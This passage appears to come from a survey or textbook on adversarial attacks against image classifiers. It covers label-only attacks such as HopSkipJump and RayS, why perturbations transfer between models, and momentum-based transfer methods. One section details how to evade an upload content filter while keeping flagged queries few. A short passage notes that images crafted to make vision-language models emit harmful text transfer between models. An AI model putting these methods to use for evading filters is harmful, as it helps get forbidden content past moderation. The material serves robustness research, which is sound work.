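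Using only signs costs about a fifth of the accuracy, as in SimBA. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate that the signs along n perpendicular directions in d dimensions give an average squared cosine of

(1/d) · [2(n − 1)/π + 1]

so the cosine is about 0.8 · √(n/d), compared with √(n/d) for exact slopes. But Sign-OPT needs only about a tenth of the queries. If both attackers spend the same number, the one using signs can test ten times as many directions and gets a cosine about 2.5 times as high.

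By this estimate, a label query at the boundary gives about as much information about the gradient as a score query. Two-sided differences take two queries per direction, so N score queries give a cosine of about 0.7 · √(N/d), compared with 0.8 · √(N/d) for N labels. Label-only attacks still need more queries overall, probably because they start from a distant image and have to work back toward the original, re-estimating the gradient at every step. A score-based attack starts at the original image and stops when it crosses the boundary.

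### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate the gradient at a point on the boundary. Let φ be 1 if an image gets a wrong label and −1 if it doesn't. In round t, the attacker does the following:

1. The attacker runs a binary search between the current misclassified image and the original, stopping at a point x_t just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. The attacker queries B copies of x_t, each moved a small distance δ in a random direction u_b, and calculates

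   v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ [φ(x_t + δu_b) − φ̄] · u_b

3. The attacker steps from x_t along v, further into the misclassified region. The first length to try is the distance from x_t to the original divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the label is wrong.

The next round begins with another binary search, along the line from the new point back to the original. Stepping away from the boundary changes the angle of this line, so that it meets the boundary closer to a right angle and therefore at a point nearer the original.

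The term φ̄ is the average of the B answers. If x_t lay exactly on a flat boundary, about half the copies would get a wrong label and the average would be close to zero. Because the binary search stops slightly to one side, perhaps 70 copies out of 100 get a wrong label, and φ̄ is 0.4. Subtracting φ̄ from each answer gives those 70 copies a weight of 0.6 each and the other 30 a weight of −1.4, so the two groups have total weights of 42 and −42. The subtraction reduces the noise in the estimate.

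Chen and colleagues used 100√t copies in round t, so that the estimates become more accurate as the image gets closer. Over the first 20 rounds, this adds up to

100 × (√1 + √2 + … + √20) ≈ 100 × 61.67 ≈ 6,167 queries

For a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, the ℓ2 version of the attack also needs about 26 queries for each binary search, or 520 over 20 rounds, and at least one per round to choose the step length. This brings the total for 20 rounds to about 6,700 queries. An attacker can complete only five rounds with 1,000 queries, and about 42 with 20,000.

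The results below are historical. They give the median ℓ2 length of the perturbation on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the target.

| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT, untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
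| OPT, targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

After 1,000 queries, the untargeted HopSkipJump attack's perturbation was shorter than 12.2, the length of a change of 8 levels to every value. After 5,000 queries, it was equivalent to changing every value by about 1.5 levels. The targeted attack took 20,000 queries to get below 12.2. It starts from an arbitrary photograph of the target class, and Chen and colleagues warn that the search may get stuck where no small move helps.

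In the ℓ2 attack, the small distance δ is roughly the distance to the original divided by the number of values in the image, or about 0.00008 for a distance of 12.2. A single grey level is 0.004, so saving the copies as ordinary image files would erase nearly all the differences between them. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) points out that many label-only attacks need substantial changes before they work on a system that accepts only such files.

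### Searching over sign patterns

Like Square Attack, RayS (2020) raises or lowers each value by the full amount, so the attacker only searches over the sign of each change.

A random pattern is almost useless because it is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the cosine between a random pattern and the gradient has a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. Only about one pattern in 70 million would have a cosine of 0.1 or more.

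RayS instead refines a single pattern of signs. The attacker starts with a plus sign for every value, which brightens the whole image, and finds the distance to the boundary by binary search. They then divide the values into two blocks, flip all the signs in one of them, and query the classifier at the current distance. If the label is wrong, the attacker keeps the flip and runs another binary search to find the shorter distance; otherwise they undo the flip. After trying both blocks, the attacker divides each in half and continues. Flipping a large block can correct many signs at once because neighbouring gradients tend to have the same sign.

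Debenedetti and colleagues found that, on ResNet-50, RayS needed 328 queries to bring the median perturbation down to 8/255, while HopSkipJump needed 3,591. But RayS works only for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, and it stops improving before it reaches very small perturbations, so HopSkipJump finds smaller ones when the attacker can make enough queries.

*ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of binary searches. The attacker flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both patterns at the current distance. If only one pattern still fools the classifier, the attacker keeps it. If both do, the attacker reduces the distance for both until at least one fails. This shows which pattern is better without measuring either one's exact distance to the boundary. A variant chooses the test distance from the median of typical boundary distances, so that one test is likely to tell the two patterns apart.

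Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker who sees only labels may do about as well as one who sees scores. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, attacked classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled. With a budget of 16/255, a vision transformer kept 49.4% robust accuracy under ADBA and 49.8% under RayS, which use only labels, compared with 50.0% under Square Attack, which uses the scores.

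SurFree, a label-only attack, failed against the same classifier on every image when given an ℓ2 budget of 2. SurFree treats the boundary as flat and uses geometry to find a point closer to the original image, without estimating a gradient. According to Mahmood and Rathbun, it can produce an adversarial example in 500 queries or fewer. The result doesn't show that SurFree is a worse attack, because it had the tighter limit in the ballot experiment. Moving all 2,000 pixels by 16 levels gives an ℓ2 length of 2.8, which is more than SurFree was allowed.

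### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to speed up the search, find a better starting direction and make perturbations harder to see. In December 2025, Xu and colleagues added momentum to Sign-OPT. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second direction that accumulates past updates and estimates the gradient at a point between this direction and the current one. They prove that an idealised version converges faster than Sign-OPT if the distance function is smooth and convex, which may not hold for a real network.

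ARS-OPT uses no surrogate model, and neither does its variant ARS-OPT-S, which draws its random directions from a space of only 56 × 56 × 3 values. Another variant, PARS-OPT, uses gradients from one or two surrogate models and tests them alongside the random directions.

The table gives the mean ℓ2 length of the perturbation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The targets were Inception-v4 and Swin, a vision transformer. QEBA is a 2020 attack that runs HopSkipJump in a smaller space.

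| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Swin, targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 44.53 | 11.65 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | None | 48.23 | 8.79 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| QEBA | None | 16.54 | 3.66 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| ARS-OPT | None | 46.60 | 9.30 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
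| ARS-OPT-S | None | 25.02 | 3.92 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT | Two | 9.91 | 3.05 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

Inception-v4 takes larger images than Swin, so a change of 8 levels to every value has a length of 16.2 instead of 12.2. These means aren't comparable with the medians from 2019, since a few difficult images can raise a mean considerably.

Momentum alone had mixed results. After 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT on Inception-v4 but clearly better on Swin. Searching in the smaller space made a larger difference than momentum on both networks. Xu and colleagues report that their methods beat 13 earlier attacks, but in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 they needed surrogates to beat QEBA, which was five years old. In the targeted attack on Swin, ARS-OPT-S had the best result without using a surrogate.

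A misclassified starting image also doesn't guarantee a small perturbation. In tests on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the perturbation's length was no greater than that of changing every pixel value by about 8 levels. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4% of images and ARS-OPT on 30.7%.

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focus on the starting direction, which most attacks choose at random or set to all plus signs. Their attacker splits the original image into small blocks, measures how strongly each contains coarse and fine patterns, and uses these statistics to draw a sign pattern. This requires no queries or surrogate. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting direction matches the signs of the gradient better than a random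 one.

The attacker then refines the pattern as in RayS, but flips whole connected regions instead of equal blocks. An equal block may cover pixels whose gradients have opposite signs, so the effects of flipping them together partly cancel. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, especially with few queries. A good starting pattern should matter most when queries are few, since a longer search can recover from a poor one.

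Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, search in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to shrink an image to a short list of numbers z and rebuild it. If G is the network that rebuilds the image, the attacker changes z to z′ and queries

x′ = x + G(z′) − G(z)

The attacker adds only the difference between the two rebuilt images to the original. The autoencoder blurs both images in largely the same way, so most of the blurring cancels out. To choose z′, the attacker estimates the direction of the boundary from labels, much as in HopSkipJump, and then searches along a semicircle, which can follow a curved boundary better than a straight line can.

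Khine and colleagues report an SSIM above 0.99 and an LPIPS below 0.01 after 5,000 queries, which makes the adversarial image about as close to the original as a high-quality JPEG copy. For targeted attacks on ResNet-50, they report perturbations six times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. The attacker needs a trained autoencoder but no surrogate classifier. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked on photographs of places and faces.

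### When some queries cost more than others

All these comparisons treat every query as equally expensive. That suits a service that charges a fixed price per image, but Debenedetti and colleagues argue that it doesn't suit a content filter. Someone trying to upload a forbidden image can submit many harmless ones without trouble. Each upload that the filter flags, however, may lead to a block or a suspended account. They therefore write the cost of an attack as

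cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

Debenedetti and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet to estimate how many queries from existing attacks would be flagged. They counted a query as flagged whenever the image kept its original label. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median perturbation of the stated size.

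| Attack | Perturbation | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2, 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2, 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2, 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2, 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

These attacks rank in the same order by flagged queries as by total queries, but some of the gaps are smaller. HopSkipJump needs 11 times as many total queries as RayS, but only about 7 times as many flagged queries.

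The ranking changes when the attacker redesigns the attacks to avoid flags. A binary search for the boundary lands on the flagged side about half the time. The attacker can instead start on the safe side and move towards the original in small steps, stopping at the first flag. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one egg to break. A compromise uses large steps until the first flag, then goes back one large step and uses small ones until the second. If the attacker wants to locate the boundary to within one part in 1,000, the methods compare as follows:

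| Search | Queries, at most | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | about 5 |
| Large steps, then small | about 63 | 2 |
| Small steps only | 1,000 | 1 |

Under the cost formula, the two-stage search is better than binary search once a flag counts about 18 times as much as an ordinary query. Using only small steps becomes the best option at about 940 times.

This method can't improve the single-query tests in Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. At a flat boundary, half of those tests get flagged whatever the attacker does, and each test reveals only a sign. OPT measures the full distance to the boundary in each direction it tries, and it can now do so with as few as one flagged query. Measuring so precisely made OPT the ℓ2 attack that needed the most queries, but it helps when the goal is to avoid flags. In the experiments, the redesigned OPT needed fewer flagged queries than the ordinary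 versions of Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, although it made more queries in total.

Of the ℓ2 attacks, a version of HopSkipJump that used OPT's gradient estimate had the fewest flagged queries. It reduced them by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that such attacks make sense only if a flagged query harms the attacker roughly 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. A system that detects long runs of similar images could make even the unflagged queries risky.

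RayS remains the best ℓ∞ attack whether we count flagged queries or all queries, and it gains more from the redesign. The new version needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, depending on the task, to reach an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. That is less than half as many as the original RayS needed, but the new version made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries overall.

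## Why does an adversarial example made on one model fool another?

An attacker who can't see the target's outputs can still make an adversarial example on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target. The surrogate has different weights and often a different architecture, so it isn't obvious why a perturbation computed on it should affect the target. Researchers can describe fairly precisely how transfer depends on the two models' gradients, but they still disagree about why separately trained models are similar enough for it to work.

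### How much of the effect carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the basic relation from the linear approximation of the loss. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at the original image, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss there. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the attacker's best perturbation on the surrogate is

δ = ε · ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂

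The target's loss then rises by about

δ · g = ε · (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖₂ = ε‖g‖₂ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's own gradient would raise the loss by ε‖g‖₂, so cos θ is the fraction of the open-box effect that survives. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, while the length of the target's gradient stays in. Some targets are therefore easier to fool than others, whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

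In a colour photograph with 150,528 values, a random direction typically has a cosine of 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, with any given gradient. A transferred perturbation whose cosine with the target model's gradient is 0.1 has only a tenth of the open-box effect, but about 39 times the effect of random noise of the same length. The earlier linear classifier's score starts at 5. An open-box perturbation of 8 levels per value lowers it by 47, while the transferred one lowers it by 4.7, so the attacker needs about 8.5 levels per value to change the label with a transferred perturbation.

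Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. The fraction of the effect that survives on the target is then 2a − 1, where a is the share of the target's total gradient magnitude, Σ|g_i|, that comes from input values where the two gradients have the same sign. If a is 55%, a tenth of the effect survives.

The relation is exact only if the target's loss is linear. Suppose that the target's gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance. The true rise in the loss then satisfies

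ε‖g‖₂ cos θ − βε²/2 ≤ rise ≤ ε‖g‖₂ cos θ + βε²/2

When the target is smooth (small β), a large cosine guarantees that the loss will rise, and a cosine near zero rules out a large rise. The error term grows with the square of the budget ε, so the cosine at the original image is less informative for larger budgets.

If the surrogate's loss is uneven, an attack with many steps may climb to a local maximum that exists only on the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues therefore also measured how much the surrogate's loss varies when the surrogate is trained on a different sample of the same data. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, think that surrogates with less training transfer better partly because their loss has less curvature.

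### Testing the relation

Demontis and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer better between models with similar gradients, using images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others. The models were support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. When the surrogate's and target's gradients had a higher cosine similarity, the transferred attack tended to cause an error closer to that of an open-box attack on the target. The correlation was statistically significant, and tests on Android malware gave similar results.

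*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a more direct test than correlation of whether gradient alignment causes transfer. The researchers trained 16 pairs of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, eight with parallel gradients and eight with perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that reducing the alignment between models also reduced transfer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

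Some transfer doesn't require aligned gradients. A random forest is a collection of decision trees and has no useful gradient, but most surrogates produced digits that fooled the forests with small perturbations. Demontis and colleagues examined the trees and found one that classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in most trees. The forests were much harder to fool on the malware data, where the attack changed only a few features.

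Large networks are a harder test. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured the cosines between the gradients of five ImageNet classifiers on 100 photographs and found them close to zero. They also moved each photograph one step along a surrogate's gradient, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 levels. The table gives these historical results as the percentage of the 100 photographs that then fooled the other model.

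| Pair of models | Average cosine | First model as surrogate | Second model as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 and ResNet-101 | 0.04 | 87% | 81% |
| ResNet-152 and ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 87% | 75% |
| ResNet-152 and VGG-16 | 0.02 | 80% | 80% |
| ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 88% | 75% |
| VGG-16 and GoogLeNet | 0.02 | 93% | 81% |

The same step fooled the surrogate on 95% to 99% of the photographs. The high transfer rates are surprising because a cosine of 0.01, though about four times the typical value for a random direction, should preserve only a hundredth of the open-box effect. The cosines also don't predict which pairs transfer best. They can't explain why ResNet-152 is a better surrogate for GoogLeNet than GoogLeNet is for ResNet-152, because the cosine is the same in both directions. The difference could come from the sizes of the targets' gradients or from how close the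 photographs are to each target's boundary.

The size of the perturbation probably explains much of the mismatch. At 23 levels, a small fraction of the open-box effect may be enough to fool another model, and the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the loss that far away. Results for small perturbations fit the relation much better. When Liu and colleagues used an iterated attack to fool each surrogate with changes of 1.2 to 1.6 levels, the other models still classified 84% to 100% of the photographs correctly.

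### Do models learn similar weights?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the linear account of adversarial examples in 2014 and also used it to explain transfer. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) summarises their argument. Different models trained on the same task learn similar functions, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights should also line up with another's.

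If each network is nearly linear around an image, limiting the attacker to fewer directions should have the same effect as lowering the budget. As with gradient estimates in score-based attacks, a random subspace with k of the d dimensions captures about √(k/d) of the gradient's length, so an ℓ2 attack confined to a random quarter of the dimensions should do about as well as an unrestricted attack with half the budget. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that PGD attacks on image classifiers follow this rule closely. This is evidence about each network separately, and the gradients of two nearly linear networks can still point in different directions.

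The linear account also predicts strong alignment between models, and Liu and colleagues argue that the cosines they measured contradict this prediction for ImageNet. If two models had nearly the same weights, a perturbation should also push both towards the same wrong label. When perturbations made on VGG-16 fooled two models, the models gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 43% of cases, depending on the pair and the attack.

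The models still agree on the wrong label far more often than they would by chance among 1,000 classes. Some wrong labels are common, but not common enough to explain this agreement. In a related test, "jigsaw puzzle" made up 7% to 15% of each model's wrong labels, so if two models' errors were independent, they would agree on that label less than 2% of the time. The models therefore seem to share some, but not all, of what determines the wrong label.

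Targeted examples made on a single surrogate are a stricter test, and they did badly. With perturbations of about 23 levels, another model gave the attacker's chosen label for at most 4% of the photographs. (Attacking several surrogates at once raises this figure considerably.)

### Overlapping directions and nearby boundaries

An attacker doesn't need to match the target's gradient exactly if many other directions also work. Suppose that the label changes once the loss has risen by γ. To first order, any perturbation of length ε succeeds if its cosine with the target's gradient is at least

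α = γ/(ε‖g‖₂)

The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of these directions can each have a cosine of α. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues proved in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that an attacker can always find this many, rounded down, as long as the image has enough dimensions. For the linear classifier above, α is 5/47, so there are 88 mutually perpendicular perturbations that each bring the score down to the boundary.

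Tramèr and colleagues used this result to search for adversarial directions around MNIST digits, with perturbations of ℓ2 length 5. For two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 25 also fooled the target. They then drew random perturbations of the same length from the space spanned by these directions. These perturbations fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time.

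Convolutional networks shared fewer adversarial directions. On average, 15 directions fooled the surrogate and only 2 of them transferred to the target, although random perturbations from the shared space still fooled the target 63% of the time. Both experiments allowed large perturbations, since a length of 5 averages about 46 brightness levels per pixel on an MNIST digit.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that larger adversarial subspaces are more likely to overlap. But the number of directions in a subspace depends mainly on how far the perturbation budget exceeds what the attacker needs to fool the surrogate. This number measures how much error in direction a transfer attack can tolerate, but it doesn't explain why the target's gradient should be close to the surrogate's.

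They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. From each test image, they moved in a straight line until each model changed its label, and compared the two distances. They did this in adversarial directions, in random directions and towards the nearest image of another class. For most pairs of models, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary, even when one model was a neural network and the other was logistic regression.

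For one pair of neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was an average of 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two models' boundaries averaged 0.32. A perturbation that goes a little past the surrogate's boundary will therefore often cross the target's too, while one that stops at the surrogate's boundary may not. This helps explain why the smallest perturbations transfer badly. In one test, Tramèr and colleagues searched for small perturbations within a single linear piece of the surrogate. They found them for 93% of the digits, but only 17% of the resulting examples transferred, compared with 95% for a full-length gradient step.

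Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five models gave to images near one ImageNet photograph. The outer boundaries of the regions where the models were correct lined up well, but VGG-16's region also contained a small hole of wrong labels. The other models had no such hole, so an adversarial example inside it would not transfer to them.

### Patterns in the data

If different models have similar boundaries, the most obvious common cause is the data. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a perturbation that requires no surrogate model. They shifted each image of a 3 or a 7 towards the other class, along the difference between the two classes' average images. A shift of ℓ2 length 4 cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. Some of the altered images showed a faint "ghost" of another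 digit, but people could still easily recognise the original one.

In one experiment, changing two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s stopped adversarial examples from transferring between a linear model and a quadratic one. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7, which required pixel values below zero. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel predicts the label alone. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and read the label from the sign of the product. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbation that fooled one didn't work on the other. Two vulnerable models that see the same pixels therefore share adversarial examples only if they also rely on similar patterns.

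In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that real images contain many patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. A small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, so two classifiers trained on similar data are likely to pick up similar patterns, and the same perturbation can fool both.

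To make this precise, they consider two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. They scale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then f is

- useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero;
- robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image.

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5 on ordinary images, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower that average by 2. The feature helps on ordinary images, but under attack the average falls to −1.5, so the feature indicates the wrong class.

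Their best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain anything useful:

1. The researchers take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a new label at random, say "cat".
2. They add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary classifier label the image "cat".
3. They save the image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. They repeat this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

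The new network classified the ordinary images well. If the perturbations had only exploited meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network would have learned nothing about real cats from them.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a training image, then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until both produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier. The adjusted image still looked more like the unrelated image than the training image. A network trained on such adjusted images nevertheless did well on ordinary ones, even when its architecture differed from the classifier's. At least some of the hidden patterns are therefore useful to more than one architecture.

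### Objections to the features account

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features, which could have helped the new network. He estimated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. This weakens the evidence from the experiment with random labels, but the traces can't explain success in a variant where the new label depends on the original class, so that every dog is labeled "cat". There, a network that learned the visible features would call real dogs cats and score worse on the test.

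In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set. He argues that the experiment with adversarial images is a special case of learning from a model's errors. This makes good accuracy after training on wrong labels less surprising. In the version with random labels, however, the new label doesn't depend on the original image, so only the perturbation can connect the altered image to its label.

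Nakkiran (2019) posed a more direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by constructing adversarial examples that do not transfer. He describes them as errors of one classifier that don't reflect anything in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and that a network trained on them learns nothing that generalises. They claim only that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples, and that this source is enough to keep ordinary classifiers vulnerable. The two results are compatible if examples that exploit shared features transfer and those that exploit one model's quirks don't.

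Targeted attacks are harder to explain this way. If an attacker adds features that really do predict "cat", other models should also label the image "cat", but on ImageNet they almost never produced the chosen label when the attacker used a single surrogate. Different networks may weight the same features differently, in which case a perturbation could lower the correct class's score on both models without giving the same wrong class the highest score on both.

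Architecture also affects how well adversarial examples transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports that ordinary PGD examples transfer poorly between convolutional networks and vision transformers, even with a budget of 16/255. One possible reason is that the two families rely on different features. But the paper also reports better transfer between them with another attack, MIG, which averages gradients over darker copies of the image. Since the models are the same, some of the poor transfer must be due to the PGD attack.

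Awad and colleagues also found that shared features can be robust. They compared ordinary surrogates with surrogates trained on adversarial examples, which should rely more on robust features. Examples from the adversarially trained surrogates reduced the average accuracy of ordinary targets to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for examples from ordinary surrogates. Against adversarially trained targets, the gap was much larger, 13.2% compared with 48.1%. They attribute this to robust features that the adversarially trained models have in common. The features account fits this result only if transfer depends on which features two models share, whether or not those features are robust.

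### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes altering the input from altering a network's internal activations. Similar networks may give similar answers to the same image but represent it differently internally. An attack on the image can then transfer, while an attack on the activations usually can't.

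The proof uses two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an image into a list of H activations, φ(x), and outputs w · φ(x). The second uses rotated activations, Q⁻¹φ(x), and rotates its weights to match. Any change to the image therefore has the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker adds the same perturbation δ to the activations of both, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). For the ℓ2 perturbation that works best on the first network, the fraction of the effect that carries over to the second is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw.

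This is the same kind of fraction as in the derivation by Demontis and colleagues, but here a random rotation makes it behave like the cosine of the angle between a fixed direction and a random one. Its average is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√H, where H is the number of activations. With 512 activations, a transferred attack would typically have about 4% of its original effect, and half the time it would push the output the wrong way.

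Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. Perturbations added to the images worked about as well on new networks as on those used to make them, or slightly worse. Perturbations added to internal activations worked on the original networks but much less often on new ones. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations haven't diverged much by that point.

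The image attack was targeted, so its transfer shows that independently trained networks can all give the attacker's chosen label. But these networks had the same architecture and only ten classes, and the smallest ℓ∞ budget was 0.25. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, that is about eight times the usual 8/255, so the experiment doesn't show that imperceptible targeted perturbations transfer this well.

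The proof also assumes what the other accounts are meant to explain, because it starts from two networks that respond identically to every altered image. Real networks trained separately agree on most ordinary images but may disagree on adversarial ones. The distinction does explain why some attacks fail to transfer even between networks that behave alike. Gupta and colleagues apply it to models that combine an image network with a language model. Earlier researchers had found that images designed to make one such model produce harmful text didn't work on others. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on the language model more like a change to its activations than like ordinary input, and report that these attacks transfer when the models' internal representations of images are sufficiently aligned.

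## What makes adversarial examples transfer better, and how much?

An attacker who takes more gradient steps fools the surrogate more often but may fool the target less often. Wang and colleagues show this in a 2026 benchmark of about a hundred published transfer attacks under common settings. In most of the tests, the surrogate was ResNet-50 and the attacker altered 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255, which often leaves visible changes. Replacing FGSM's single step with ten smaller ones doubled the success rate on ResNet-50, to 99.6%. But it lowered the rate on the targets, from 54.6% to 36.5% on VGG-16 and from 11.9% to 7.5% on a vision transformer.

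In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compare this to underfitting and overfitting in training. FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because it relies on a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate far from the original image. The iterated attack "overfits" because it follows the surrogate's loss closely and may end at a local maximum that the target doesn't have. An adversarial example fitted too closely to one model does badly on others, just as a network that memorises its training images does badly on new ones. Most methods for improving transfer are designed to prevent this overfitting.

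### Momentum

Dong and colleagues added momentum to iterated FGSM. At each step, the attacker adds the new gradient to a running total and moves the image according to the signs of that total:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L(x_t, y)/‖∇L(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

In this attack, called MI-FGSM, the decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count. With μ = 0 the attack is ordinary iterated FGSM, and with μ = 1 every past gradient counts fully. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm keeps an unusually large one from dominating the total.

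Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, 2, −1 and 2 over four steps. Iterated FGSM moves the value up, up, down and up. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, so MI-FGSM moves it up every time. The brief reversal at the third step, which may come from a small bump in the surrogate's loss, doesn't change the direction.

Momentum may also help by making the perturbation larger. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that attackers often set the step size to ε/T for T steps, which keeps the total change within the budget ε without clipping. A value then changes by the full ε only if every step moves it in the same direction. In the example, iterated FGSM ends with a change of ε/2 and MI-FGSM with a change of ε. FGSM also changes nearly every value by the full ε, which may be partly why it transfers better than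 its iterated version.

A 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this. They ran a 100-step attack with steps large enough to change each photograph by about 23 levels on average (root mean square). With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the other four models still classified 11% to 19% of the photographs correctly, about as many as after the single large step described in the previous section. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate, however, the other models classified 19% to 39% correctly after the 100-step attack and 17% to 25% after the single step, so overfitting also depends on the surrogate.

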